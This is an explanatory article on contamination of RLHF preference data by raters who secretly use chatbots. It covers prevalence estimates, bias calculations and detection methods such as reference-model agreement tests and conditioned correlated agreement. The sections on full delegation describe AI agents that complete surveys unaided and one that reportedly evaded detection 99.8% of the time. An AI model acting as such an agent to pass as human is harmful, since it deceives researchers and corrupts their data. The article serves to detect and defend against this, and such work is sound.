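# Verifying that human preference ratings are made without language models

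## How preference data is collected and what changes when a model does the rating

Preference data records which of two or more AI-generated answers a person judged better. Companies that build large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people called raters to make these judgments. They use the data to train their models and to compare versions. Most of the demand comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

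RLHF assumes that each judgment is the rater's own, but a rater can now paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The review article *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts the reported use of language models in text-heavy crowd work generally at nearly one third. A rating is model-assisted if the rater used a language model to form, write or check the judgment. How much harm such a rating does depends on how each choice is recorded and used in training.

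### How a rater makes one label

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the basic preference record as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is a prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and Z is the pairwise label, which is 1 if the rater prefers y₁ and 0 if the rater prefers y₂. The prompt might be a request for advice on sleeping better. The rater reads two answers, perhaps a single plain sentence and a long list with headings, and clicks the one they judge better under the buyer's written instructions.

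Many projects also ask raters how strong their preference is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the scale to a binary signal before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Some projects also ask for a rationale, a short written explanation of the choice.

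The label records only that one answer was rated better than the other, and both may be right or both wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the ratings hard to check. Two careful raters can legitimately disagree, so there is usually no answer key.

### From labels to a trained model

Developers cannot ask a person about every sentence a model produces during training. They fit a second model, the reward model, which imitates the raters' choices and can then score any answer. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

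P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%.

Engineers take an existing language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number, the score. They run the chosen and the rejected answer through the model and compute the loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is large when the rejected answer scores higher. They then adjust the model to reduce the loss, and repeat this over the whole dataset. If 55 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the difference in scores that best fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.20.

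The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Without it, training can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. In both cases the raters influence the result only through their choices, so no other human input can correct an error in those choices.

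### Who the raters are

Some raters work on crowd platforms, where anyone who meets the entry requirements can take small tasks, usually paid at a fixed sum each. Others work through vendors, companies that recruit and manage raters for AI developers. Liu and colleagues name Scale AI, Appen and Outlier as examples. A few developers employ raters directly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the typical setting as a managed production system staffed through crowdwork or contractor arrangements, rather than a laboratory study.

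According to Lambert, a smaller vendor contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. He says that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs the buyer about $1 or more, and at times above $10 per prompt. That price also has to cover the vendor's expenses. A language model's judgment on the same pair costs less than a cent.

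Liu and colleagues treat the relation between company and rater as a moral hazard problem because judging carefully takes effort that the company cannot observe directly. A rater paid a fixed sum per task earns more per hour by finishing sooner, and a chatbot can read two long answers in seconds.

### Four things that people confuse

Complaints about raters "using AI" run together several practices that do quite different things to a dataset.

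A rater may decide alone that answer B is better, write a rationale, and then ask a chatbot to tidy the English, especially if they are working in a second language. The pairwise label is still human, but the rationale is now partly machine text, which is a problem if the developer wanted the rater's own words.

Asking a chatbot which answer to choose differs from other uses of a chatbot, although they can look similar to an observer. The rater may paste in the prompt and both answers and accept the chatbot's choice, or form a view first and drop it if the chatbot disagrees. The distinction depends on who determined the choice. A rater who consults a model on every pair but regularly overrules it has let the model decide only some of those pairs.

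In full delegation, an AI agent (a language model that can operate a web browser) does the whole task without human judgment. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that read the instructions, click through consent forms and fill in questionnaires with little or no help after launch. One person can run such agents on several studies at once. The evidence comes from online behavioural studies, not rating projects, but choosing between two texts is hardly more demanding for an agent than filling in a questionnaire.

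Account fraud doesn't require AI. Someone the vendor admitted to the rater pool (the set of people cleared to work on a project) may lend or sell their account to a stranger, who may judge every pair honestly and unaided. The labels are then human, but the stranger may lack the expertise or background that the developer paid for. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* covers two studies that traced most quality problems in online surveys to poor methods or fraudulent users, while also describing AI agents as a new threat. The proportions may differ in rating projects. Checking identity documents can expose the stranger but won't detect a genuine account holder who uses a chatbot.

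Rilla and colleagues classify both help with wording and advice on answers as partial mediation, on a continuum with full delegation. That suits research in which participants mostly write text. In preference data, the rater's choice is what trains the reward model, so the important distinction is between using a model to help explain a choice and using one to help make it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* makes a similar distinction: when consulting a model shapes the response itself and not only its wording, the data look human but carry the model's distortions.

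### What contamination does to the numbers

Many developers openly buy model judgments, known as AI feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data "low-noise and high-bias". A developer who knows which kind it has can plan for its faults, and there is a case for letting raters use models if they disclose it. When raters use models without disclosing it, the developer pays for human ratings but gets labels that partly reflect the judgments of existing models, and then treats those labels as evidence of what people want.

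The effect is easy to calculate. Let c be the contamination share, the fraction of labels in a dataset that a model rather than a person determined. Then

observed preference = (1 − c) × human rate + c × model rate

Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model picks A 85% of the time, and the model makes a share c = 0.3 of the ratings. A will then win 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.64, or 64%, of the comparisons in the dataset. The Bradley–Terry score gap between the answers rises from 0.20 to 0.58, so the reward model learns a preference nearly three times as strong as the one people hold.

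The size of the error is c × (model rate − human rate), here nine percentage points. Contamination therefore causes no error on pairs where models and people agree, and the most where they differ, which is also where a human label is worth the extra money. It can also reverse a result. If only 45% of people preferred A and the model still picked it 85% of the time, a contamination share above 12.5% would make A the apparent favourite.

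The formula treats c as the same for every pair, but it almost certainly varies. Raters have more reason to ask for help with long or technical answers than with short ones, so c could be much higher for the difficult pairs in a dataset even if its average is modest.

### Random error and shared bias

Preference data has always contained errors, and developers have learned to tolerate many of them. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who chooses at random on some fraction of pairs. If random choices replace the model's picks on 30% of pairs in the example, answer A's share is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.535. A's lead shrinks, but it would disappear only if every label were random. Individual errors in both directions cancel out as the number of labels grows.

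Collecting more labels does not average out a bias that all the contaminated labels share. With 10,000 labels, the observed rate in the contaminated example would be within about one percentage point of 64%, and further labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

Raters who consult different chatbots may still make the same mistakes, because different models' errors can be correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave language models preference pairs with trusted reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each agreed with the reference on 91–93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues calculate the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 +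 (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Here that gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

The errors of leading models from different providers were about as correlated as those of models from one provider (0.42 against 0.40). Leading models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of small open-weight models (0.07), so raters who consulted a wide mixture of models would do less damage than raters who all used the same few popular products. The experiment included no human raters, so applying it to model-assisted rating is an inference, though a fairly direct one when a rater simply copies the model's verdict.

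Some of the biases that model judges share can be identified. *CARE* (2026), a method for combining the votes of several model judges, treats features such as verbosity and formality as hidden factors that shift all the judges' ratings in the same direction. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of how wordy a text was correlated with its length at 0.87, against 0.44 for human raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found an 89.5% preference for structured answers in tests of reward models and model judges. If raters copy such verdicts, an AI system trained on their labels will drift towards long answers full of headings, whether or not its users like them.

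Human error is not purely random either, so it differs from model error in degree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled opinion on the value-laden questions they are asked, and show in two datasets that raters' inconsistency leans in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This weakens any claim that labels made without a model purely reflect what people want. But it does not make a model's choices better, because replacing an unsure person with a model that gives a definite answer hides the uncertainty that Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to measure.

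Developers also can't count on noticing the damage during training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted growing fractions of the labels used to train reward models and found that the reward signal halved once between one-sixth and one-third of them were corrupted. Pairwise accuracy, the standard measure of how often a reward model ranks two answers in the same order as the labels, barely moved. Having a model choose 30% of the labels is milder than corrupting 30%, since the model will often pick the answer the rater would have chosen. But accuracy is an even weaker check when the contamination comes from the rater pool, because the labels developers hold back for testing come from the same raters, and a reward model that has learned the chatbots' bias will score well against them.

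## How many raters use language models

A developer needs a rough idea of the contamination share to use the contamination formula. Researchers have published several estimates of how often crowd workers and survey participants use language models, but they counted different things: text that looked machine-written, people who admitted using a model, and survey responses that an AI agent appeared to have completed. All the estimates come from writing tasks or surveys, not from rating work.

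### The 2023 summarization study

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimates that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries they submitted. The workers did the task around 1 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Each read the abstract of a medical paper and wrote a summary of about 100 words for $1. The researchers collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. They chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the estimate probably overstates how much crowd workers used language models overall at that time.

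Existing detection tools performed poorly on this kind of text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. The human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers generated 320 machine examples by giving ChatGPT the task's instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of examples held back from training, and on 97% when the summaries were of abstracts that were not in the training data.

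The classifier gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability that ChatGPT had written it. Counting summaries above 50% as machine-written gave 21, or 46%, and counting only those above 98% gave 15, or 33%. The published range is the gap between these two results, not a margin of error. The margin of error is much wider because there are so few summaries, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 45% for the 98% threshold and 31% to 61% for the 50% threshold.

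The task page also logged keystrokes and pasting, which the researchers used afterwards to check the classifier but not to calculate the percentages. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, presumably unaided, and the classifier labelled all five as human. They pasted text into the other 41, but this alone was weak evidence of language model use, because many had copied phrases or whole passages from the abstract they were summarizing. So the researchers measured the longest stretch of text that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 cases the overlap was below 10%, which suggests that the pasted text came from somewhere else, and the classifier labelled ten of those 13 as machine-written.

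Both checks support the classifier, but five summaries are too few to establish its false-positive rate, the share of unaided workers it wrongly flags. A classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still flag none of the five about one time in twenty.

Other estimates for writing tasks vary widely with the platform and the rules. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment that estimated model use at around 30% on a summarization task. Instructions and obstacles to pasting cut it by about half. Rilla and colleagues found that up to 45% of submissions to their own studies contained answers evidently produced with a model's involvement. Xu and Malkin recorded how participants typed and pasted, and found model use rates of 8% on the research platform Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical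 Turk.

### What participants admit

Asking people whether they use language models avoids the problem of classifying text. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed people recruited from an online research platform, and 34% reported using a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an article from Stanford's business school, identifies the platform as Prolific and puts the sample at around 800 people. The researchers promised participants that admitting to model use would not affect their eligibility for later studies.

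With 800 people, random variation is only about three percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether participants answered honestly. Some may have doubted the promise, and others may have been embarrassed to admit using a model, since many of those who said they never did called the practice cheating or a disservice to research. If so, 34% is an underestimate for Prolific at the time, though not necessarily for other platforms.

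The figure counts people who had ever used a model for such questions, not answers that a model had written. About a quarter of participants said they sometimes used one, and less than a tenth said they did so very frequently. If the 25% who "sometimes" used a model did so for one answer in five, and the remaining 9% did so for four in five, a model would have contributed to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%, of all answers. If the occasional users did so for half their answers and the frequent users for all of them, the share would be about 22%.

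Even those shares are higher than the corresponding contamination share, because the most common reason people gave for using a model was needing help to express their thoughts. A rater who wants that help may still make the choice alone. Confusion is a more worrying reason, because many of those who used a model said they did so when they found the instructions unclear, and rating guidelines can be long and hard to apply.

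Model use also varied between groups. Participants who were newer to Prolific, or who identified as male, Black, Republican or college-educated, were more likely to report it. If the same happened in a rater pool, model output would replace the preferences of some groups more than those of others, and a developer who had recruited a balanced pool would still get unbalanced data.

### What researchers notice

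Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in natural language processing, between 15 August 2025 and 15 March 2026. Of these, 100 had run crowdsourcing studies that collected free-text answers, and 44 of the 100 had seen answers they believed a language model had written.

This 44% is a share of researchers, not workers, so a researcher who saw one suspicious answer among thousands would be counted. The other 56% did not necessarily have clean data. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen model use, a higher rate than among those with one or two years. They may have run more studies, but Velutharambath and colleagues also think that some researchers missed cases or never looked for them.

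The 44 researchers relied mostly on subjective evidence. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like writing style, and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. Only five used automated detection tools. The clearest evidence came from the nine researchers whose workers volunteered that they had used a model.

Almost all of the 44 had seen the problem coming. Forty-one had expected model use before they collected data, and 31 of those took precautions:

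| Precaution | Researchers, of 31 |
|---|---|
| Warned workers about using language models | 21 |
| Attention checks | 19 |
| Disabled copying and pasting | 10 |
| Added CAPTCHA tasks, puzzles meant to stop bots | 6 |

These researchers saw model use despite their precautions, but the precautions may still have reduced it. Five of the ten who expected the problem but took no precautions said they did not know what to do. After finding suspect answers, 25 of the 44 removed them from the data, while six kept them without any special treatment.

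Some of this work resembles rating more closely than the summarization study does. Of the 100 with experience, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate model output and 38 to train machine learning models. But the survey covered free-text answers, so the signals the researchers described apply to rationales and not to pairwise labels. Nine of Velutharambath and colleagues' 155 respondents also reported using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

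### Full delegation

Estimates of how often people get help from a model are weak evidence of how often they have an AI agent do the whole task. Two preprints have tried to measure how common agents are across several survey platforms, and their results appear to conflict.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Chen and colleagues developed tests that separated verified human participants from three AI agents run with various prompts. They then put the tests into surveys on seven online platforms. The share of participants who failed ranged from 6% to 41%, compared with 2.4% among people they tested in person.

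The in-person result can be used to correct the online ones. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the true share of agents is (observed rate − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024). The 41% platform would then have about 40% agents and the 6% platform about 4%. This assumes that people fail the tests as rarely online as they do in front of a researcher, but someone rushing through a survey at home may fail more often. If the false-positive rate online were 5%, the estimate for the 6% platform would fall to about 1%, and the estimate for the 41% platform only to about 38%.

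In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions across ten platforms. They used six behavioural indicators and an automated check of the environment in which each response was completed, and flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots, which give poor and inconsistent answers, than that of agents built on language models.

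Gordon told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that in a pilot the check caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and passed all 124 that people had completed. The agents were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and one that Prolific had built, and each completed 25 surveys. The pilot is good evidence that the check recognises those agents, but it doesn't show how well the check works against an agent built specifically to avoid detection.

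Prolific has a financial interest in the result. It funded the study and created the detection tool. Two of the authors, including Gordon, work for Prolific, and a third once advised it. The remaining authors, who are academics, told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. The preprint reports that panels that recruit their own participants, as Prolific does, supply better data than marketplaces that resell access to people. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, has since used the findings in an open letter to argue that the threat from agents is "more hypothetical than empirical".

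The two preprints disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Both found large differences between platforms, and Chen and colleagues conclude that some platforms currently seem to have a low rate of agents. Gordon and colleagues recruited only people with high approval ratings, which should screen out some bad accounts. They also saw evidence of participants using language models to improve their answers, particularly on open-ended or difficult questions. This evidence matters more to a developer worried about raters than the low count of agents.

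### Does capability show prevalence?

The disagreement over agents began with *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), which describes an agent that answers surveys by itself and evaded detection 99.8% of the time in Westwood's tests. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a person. In an interview with 404 Media, he went further and said that survey responses in general could no longer be trusted to come from real people.

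Westwood's critics accept that such agents can exist but say he has not shown that they are common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he conflates three things: a person who uses a model to help with answers, an agent that completes a survey when a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates an account on a survey platform without human involvement. Westwood tested an agent on individual surveys. They argue that, to damage a platform's data, an agent would also need an account with a credible history and would have to evade the checks that platforms such as Prolific run on devices and on behaviour across many surveys.

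They also object that Westwood has not released his code, so nobody else can repeat the test. They add that Westwood and Samuel Frederick, in a 2026 follow-up that reports actual contamination, did not publish their questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis, and gave no sign of having applied routine measures against model use before reporting how many responses they flagged. Gordon also co-wrote this reply, and Rothschild formerly advised Prolific. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026, and its authors then posted it themselves.

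Westwood has a comparable objection to Gordon's preprint. He told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the result because Prolific has not made its checker available to them. Each side has withheld the tool the other would need to test its main claim. Westwood also declined an invitation to work on the preprint and pointed to Prolific's financial stake.

Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested in 2026, based on patterns in response times, that bots might already have entered one of their Prolific datasets. Chetverikov showed that such patterns are not enough to establish the presence of bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accept this but maintain that online studies are vulnerable.

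The critics are right that a working agent is not evidence that many agents are in use. But Westwood's demonstration limits what anyone can infer from a low detection rate, because if some agents can pass the checks, a rate of 1% includes only the agents that were caught. Whether a low rate means few agents are in use depends mainly on whether people who run agents for money use ordinary commercial ones, which Prolific's check recognised every time, or build better ones. The evidence so far suggests that they use commercial agents or still cruder tools, but Gordon himself said he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

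### Reports from paid AI training work

The evidence from rating work itself is testimony. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media on 22 September, that vendors had removed contractors from OpenAI projects for using AI. He spoke to three anonymous contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers to real users, and others review their colleagues' work.

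Another document bars reviewers from using AI or AI-detection tools, describing the detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers instead judge the overall pattern, including repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. Two of the three contractors said that people had been removed for using AI, and one of them said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for the vendor Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that the company removes anyone it confirms has done so.

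A fourth contractor told Cox that they paid no attention and chose at random, or deliberately picked the worst answer, which corrupts the data without a chatbot. Deliberately reversed labels move the observed preference twice as far as the same number of random ones. A reviewer who looks for very fast work could easily mistake a rater like this for someone using AI.

*New Scientist* had published similar accounts in June 2026, using pseudonyms. According to a summary by HuffPost Greece, a worker called Alice said the practice was very widespread. She said every company she had worked for had clear rules against it, but she did not think they could stop it. She blamed poor pay and projects that end without warning. Another worker, Bob, used AI in his own training work against the rules and was then promoted to a job that included catching others. He and his colleagues found chatbots open in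 other browser tabs. They also found folders whose names revealed that their owners were using AI. He described management as wavering between mild tolerance and an outright ban. Bob worked for Outlier, the platform owned by Scale AI, according to an extract from the article reposted by the forum user Infrapink.

A third worker, Carol, was terrified of losing her income, so she began using a model to check her work against the project guidelines. Later she put everything through one. Her account suggests that raters may find it hard to keep using a model only to check their judgments, even if they did not intend at first to let it make them.

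Work on the Outlier platform includes preference rating. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (October 2026) quotes Outlier's general instructions, under which workers choose the better of two models' answers and justify the choice. The article covers a study of 35 European workers on the platform, many of whom relied on it for 70–100% of their income. Outlier claims to have more than 900,000 registered "experts".

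The testimony is good evidence that raters in this industry use models, that vendors prohibit it, and that vendors catch some of them. It doesn't show what share of raters use models, because workers who agree to discuss cheating with a journalist are not a random sample, and Alice can speak only for the companies she has worked for. The number of removals doesn't show this either, because it depends on how many people use models, how many of those the reviewers catch, and how many honest workers they remove by mistake. The accounts also rarely distinguish using AI to write a justification from using it to make the choice.

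Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told *New Scientist* that even 10% human data is enough to prevent model collapse, the severe loss of ability that can follow when developers train models on machine-generated text. But 10% human labels would not protect preference data from shared bias, which is a different problem. In the earlier example, a contamination share of 90% would turn a 55% preference for answer A into 82%.

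### No figure for preference labels

None of these researchers or reporters measured how many preference labels a language model had determined. The 33–46% figure is a share of summaries, the 34% is a share of survey participants, and the 6–41% is a share of failed tests. A developer who uses any of them as the share of preference labels that models determined is guessing.

The true figure could be higher, because judging two long answers and writing a justification takes at least as much work as summarizing an abstract, and language models are far better at it than they were in 2023. It could also be lower, because raters at Outlier and Mercor are explicitly banned from using models and risk losing their income, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers were not told to avoid them. The figure may also differ between projects at the same vendor, since Bob's managers could not settle on one policy.

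Zhang and colleagues' method would be the easiest to adapt. A developer could ask raters whether they had used a model on a specific recent task to word the rationale, check their choice or make the choice. Raters would find it harder to believe the promise that an honest answer will have no consequences, though, when their contract allows them to be removed for using a model. An independent researcher who did not pass individual answers to the vendor would probably get franker replies.

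## Why a bare choice hides model use, and what statistics can recover

Researchers could examine text when they estimated model use in summaries and survey answers, but a pairwise label has no vocabulary, punctuation or style. It holds at most one bit of information, and an eight-point strength scale raises the maximum only to three. A rater can also read a chatbot's verdict on a phone and click the same answer without pasting anything into the task.

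The model's choice is also often the one an unaided person would make. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a paper on AI systems that propose research ideas, compared human verdicts with those of two model judges on 150 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on 82% of pairs, and each matched the human verdict on about 64–65%, while two human annotators in this sample matched each other on only 44%. Most disagreements between people and models involved a tie, since they picked opposite winners on only 7–10% of pairs.

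One label reveals almost nothing about how the rater made it. Suppose a developer compares each label with a reference model's choice, and that raters who copy a chatbot match the reference on 95% of pairs while unaided raters match it on 70%. If 30% of the labels in the dataset come from a model, a label that matches the reference has a 37% chance of coming from a model, up from 30%. The developer can learn more only by pooling many labels from the same rater.

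### Testing agreement with a reference model

The simplest test counts how often each rater picks the same answer as the reference model. It requires nothing extra from the rater and little from the developer. The 70% and 95% in the example are illustrative, but they show how much evidence the test can provide.

Each match adds ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.31 to the case that the rater is copying, and each mismatch subtracts ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79. One mismatch cancels about six matches. A rater who copies every verdict matches 95% of the time, so the average gain per label is

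0.95 × 0.31 − 0.05 × 1.79 ≈ 0.20

Evidence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, which takes about 35 labels on average. These odds reflect the labels alone. If only one rater in ten copies, the odds that a given rater is copying start at 1 to 9, and the labels raise them to about 111 to 1.

Occasional use is much harder to find. A rater who asks a model about one pair in five matches the reference on 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 75% of pairs. Each label then provides only 0.006 nats of evidence, so the developer needs about 1,100 labels. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 labels a week as an example of a rater's workload, and at that rate the test would take more than a week. Halving the share of assisted pairs to one in ten roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

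The 95% also assumes that the rater and the developer use the same model or very similar ones. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, compared three model judges from different companies. Any two of them agreed on 82–91% of the pairs where neither called a tie. The table uses 82% and 91% for a rater whose chatbot differs from the reference model.

| What the rater does | Matches with the reference | Evidence per label (nats) | Labels for 1,000 to 1 |
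|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference model on every pair | 95% | 0.20 | 35 |
| Copies a similar model on every pair | 91% | 0.13 | 53 |
| Copies a less similar model on every pair | 82% | 0.038 | 183 |
| Copies the reference model on one pair in five | 75% | 0.006 | 1,100 |

### Honest raters who share the model's taste

The test considers only two kinds of rater, one who matches the reference on 70% of pairs and one who matches on 95%, but an honest rater may be neither. Someone who likes long, well-organized answers, as many models do, might match the reference on 90% of pairs without using a model. Each of their labels would add an average of about 0.10 nats of evidence for model use, so the odds against them would reach 1,000 to 1 after about 72 labels, and collecting more would make the wrong conclusion look even more certain.

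With these settings, the test eventually flags any unaided rater who matches the reference on more than about 85% of pairs. Tuning it to detect raters who use a model on one pair in five lowers that limit to about 73%, only three points above the average honest rater. The false-positive rate therefore depends on how widely honest raters differ in their agreement with the model. A developer can measure that only with raters it knows to be unaided, and on the same kind of pairs. A baseline from one group of people may not fit another. In Wu's experiments, participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, on 56.1% of pairs, while the researchers and annotators who built the dataset had agreed with each other on 63%.

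The test is stronger on pairs where unaided raters seldom choose the model's answer. If they choose it only 30% of the time, each copied label gives about 0.96 nats of evidence, and eight labels are enough. But the developer needs trustworthy human labels to find such pairs, and a rater with unusual taste will still look suspicious.

The match rate with the reference model can also give an estimate of contamination across a whole rater pool without accusing individual raters. If unaided raters match the model on 70% of pairs, contaminated labels match on 95%, and the pool matches on 75%, the contamination share is (0.75 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 20%. With 10,000 labels, sampling error is only about ±3.5 points. An error in the match rate for unaided raters matters far more. If that rate is 65%, the contamination share is 33%, and if it is 75%, the share is zero.

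Many developers check raters against a human expert instead. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a careful rater from one who guesses on some pairs. Even the best possible test needed 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of their four datasets, because people's preferences on most pairs in those datasets were close to evenly split. They point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the rating. Expert checks are also poorly suited to catching labels copied from a model, since a good model will often agree with the expert.

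### Comparing raters with one another

Some statistical methods estimate each rater's reliability from the labels alone, with no expert and no answer key. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each rater a competence β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

A rater's competence, β, is 1 for a careful rater, 0 for one who clicks at random, and −1 for one who deliberately picks the worse answer. Shejole and colleagues' algorithm alternates between estimating the answers' scores and the raters' competence until the estimates settle. It worked well with many random and adversarial raters, but they did not model people who copy a shared chatbot. Such raters agree with each other, so if there are enough of them, the estimated scores will move towards the chatbot's preferences and the copiers will appear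 highly competent.

Peer prediction, a family of methods first developed to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check, has a similar weakness. It scores raters by how well their answers agree with those of their peers. One version, correlated agreement, adds a point when two raters agree on the same item and subtracts one when their answers to two different items agree. The subtraction removes the credit a rater would get for giving the same answer to every item. If only 5% of messages are toxic, someone who always answers "not toxic" will agree with most colleagues, but will agree with them just as often when they are judging different messages, and so scores zero on average.

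This safeguard can fail when raters copy the same chatbot, because they can score higher than unaided raters. Suppose that unaided raters agree on 70% of pairs and choose A and B equally often. Their answers to different pairs match half the time by chance, so their average score is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Two raters who copy the same chatbot might agree on 90% of pairs and, with the same chance agreement, would score 0.40.

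### Conditioned correlated agreement

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, remove the credit for copying by comparing raters only on pairs where the developer's own model made the same choice. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer has a popular language model label the pairs, or a fraction of them, and sorts the pairs into groups by the model's choice.
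2. Within each group, the developer counts how often two raters of the same pair gave each combination of labels, and compares that with the frequency expected if their labels were unrelated. Any combination that occurs more often than expected counts as agreement. With two options, this normally means that both raters chose the same answer.
3. For each of a rater's labels, the developer picks at random a peer who judged the same pair, the bonus question, and adds a point if the two agree.
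4. The developer then picks another pair that the peer judged in the same group, the penalty question. If the rater's label on the first pair agrees with the peer's label on this one, the rater loses a point.
5. The developer averages the points within each group and combines the groups according to their size.

Suppose that on 60% of the pairs where the developer's model chose A, 90% of unaided raters also choose A, and on the other 40% of those pairs, only 40% of them do. Overall, unaided raters choose A 70% of the time. Two of them agree on 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 70% of the pairs they both judged. When they judge different pairs, their choices match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.12.

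A rater who copies the model chooses A on every pair in the group. An honest peer agrees with that choice 70% of the time, whether on the same pair or a different one, so the copier scores zero. The copied label adds no information beyond what the developer's model already supplied. A rater who asks the model about one pair in five scores 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.10, which would be hard to distinguish from an honest rater's 0.12 without a great many labels.

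An honest rater who shares the model's taste scores better here than in the agreement test, but still badly. If they chose A on 90% of these pairs and departed from the model only where its choice was unpopular, they would score about 0.06. The mechanism measures how much a rater's labels add to the model's, whether or not the rater used a model. That may be what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to keep buying someone's labels, but a low score doesn't prove that the person broke the rules.

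### What the mechanism assumes

At least two raters must judge each pair, and each rater must judge many pairs. According to Wu, standard reward modelling assumes that one label per pair is enough. A developer who collects only one would have to pay for a second label on every pair used in the check, but raters would not have to do anything unfamiliar. To estimate the frequencies in the second step, Zhang and colleagues also treat all raters as interchangeable and all pairs as draws from the same source, which fits preference rating only loosely. They also assume that human judgment is the standard, and warn that the scores could reward the wrong kind of agreement if models become much better than people at the task.

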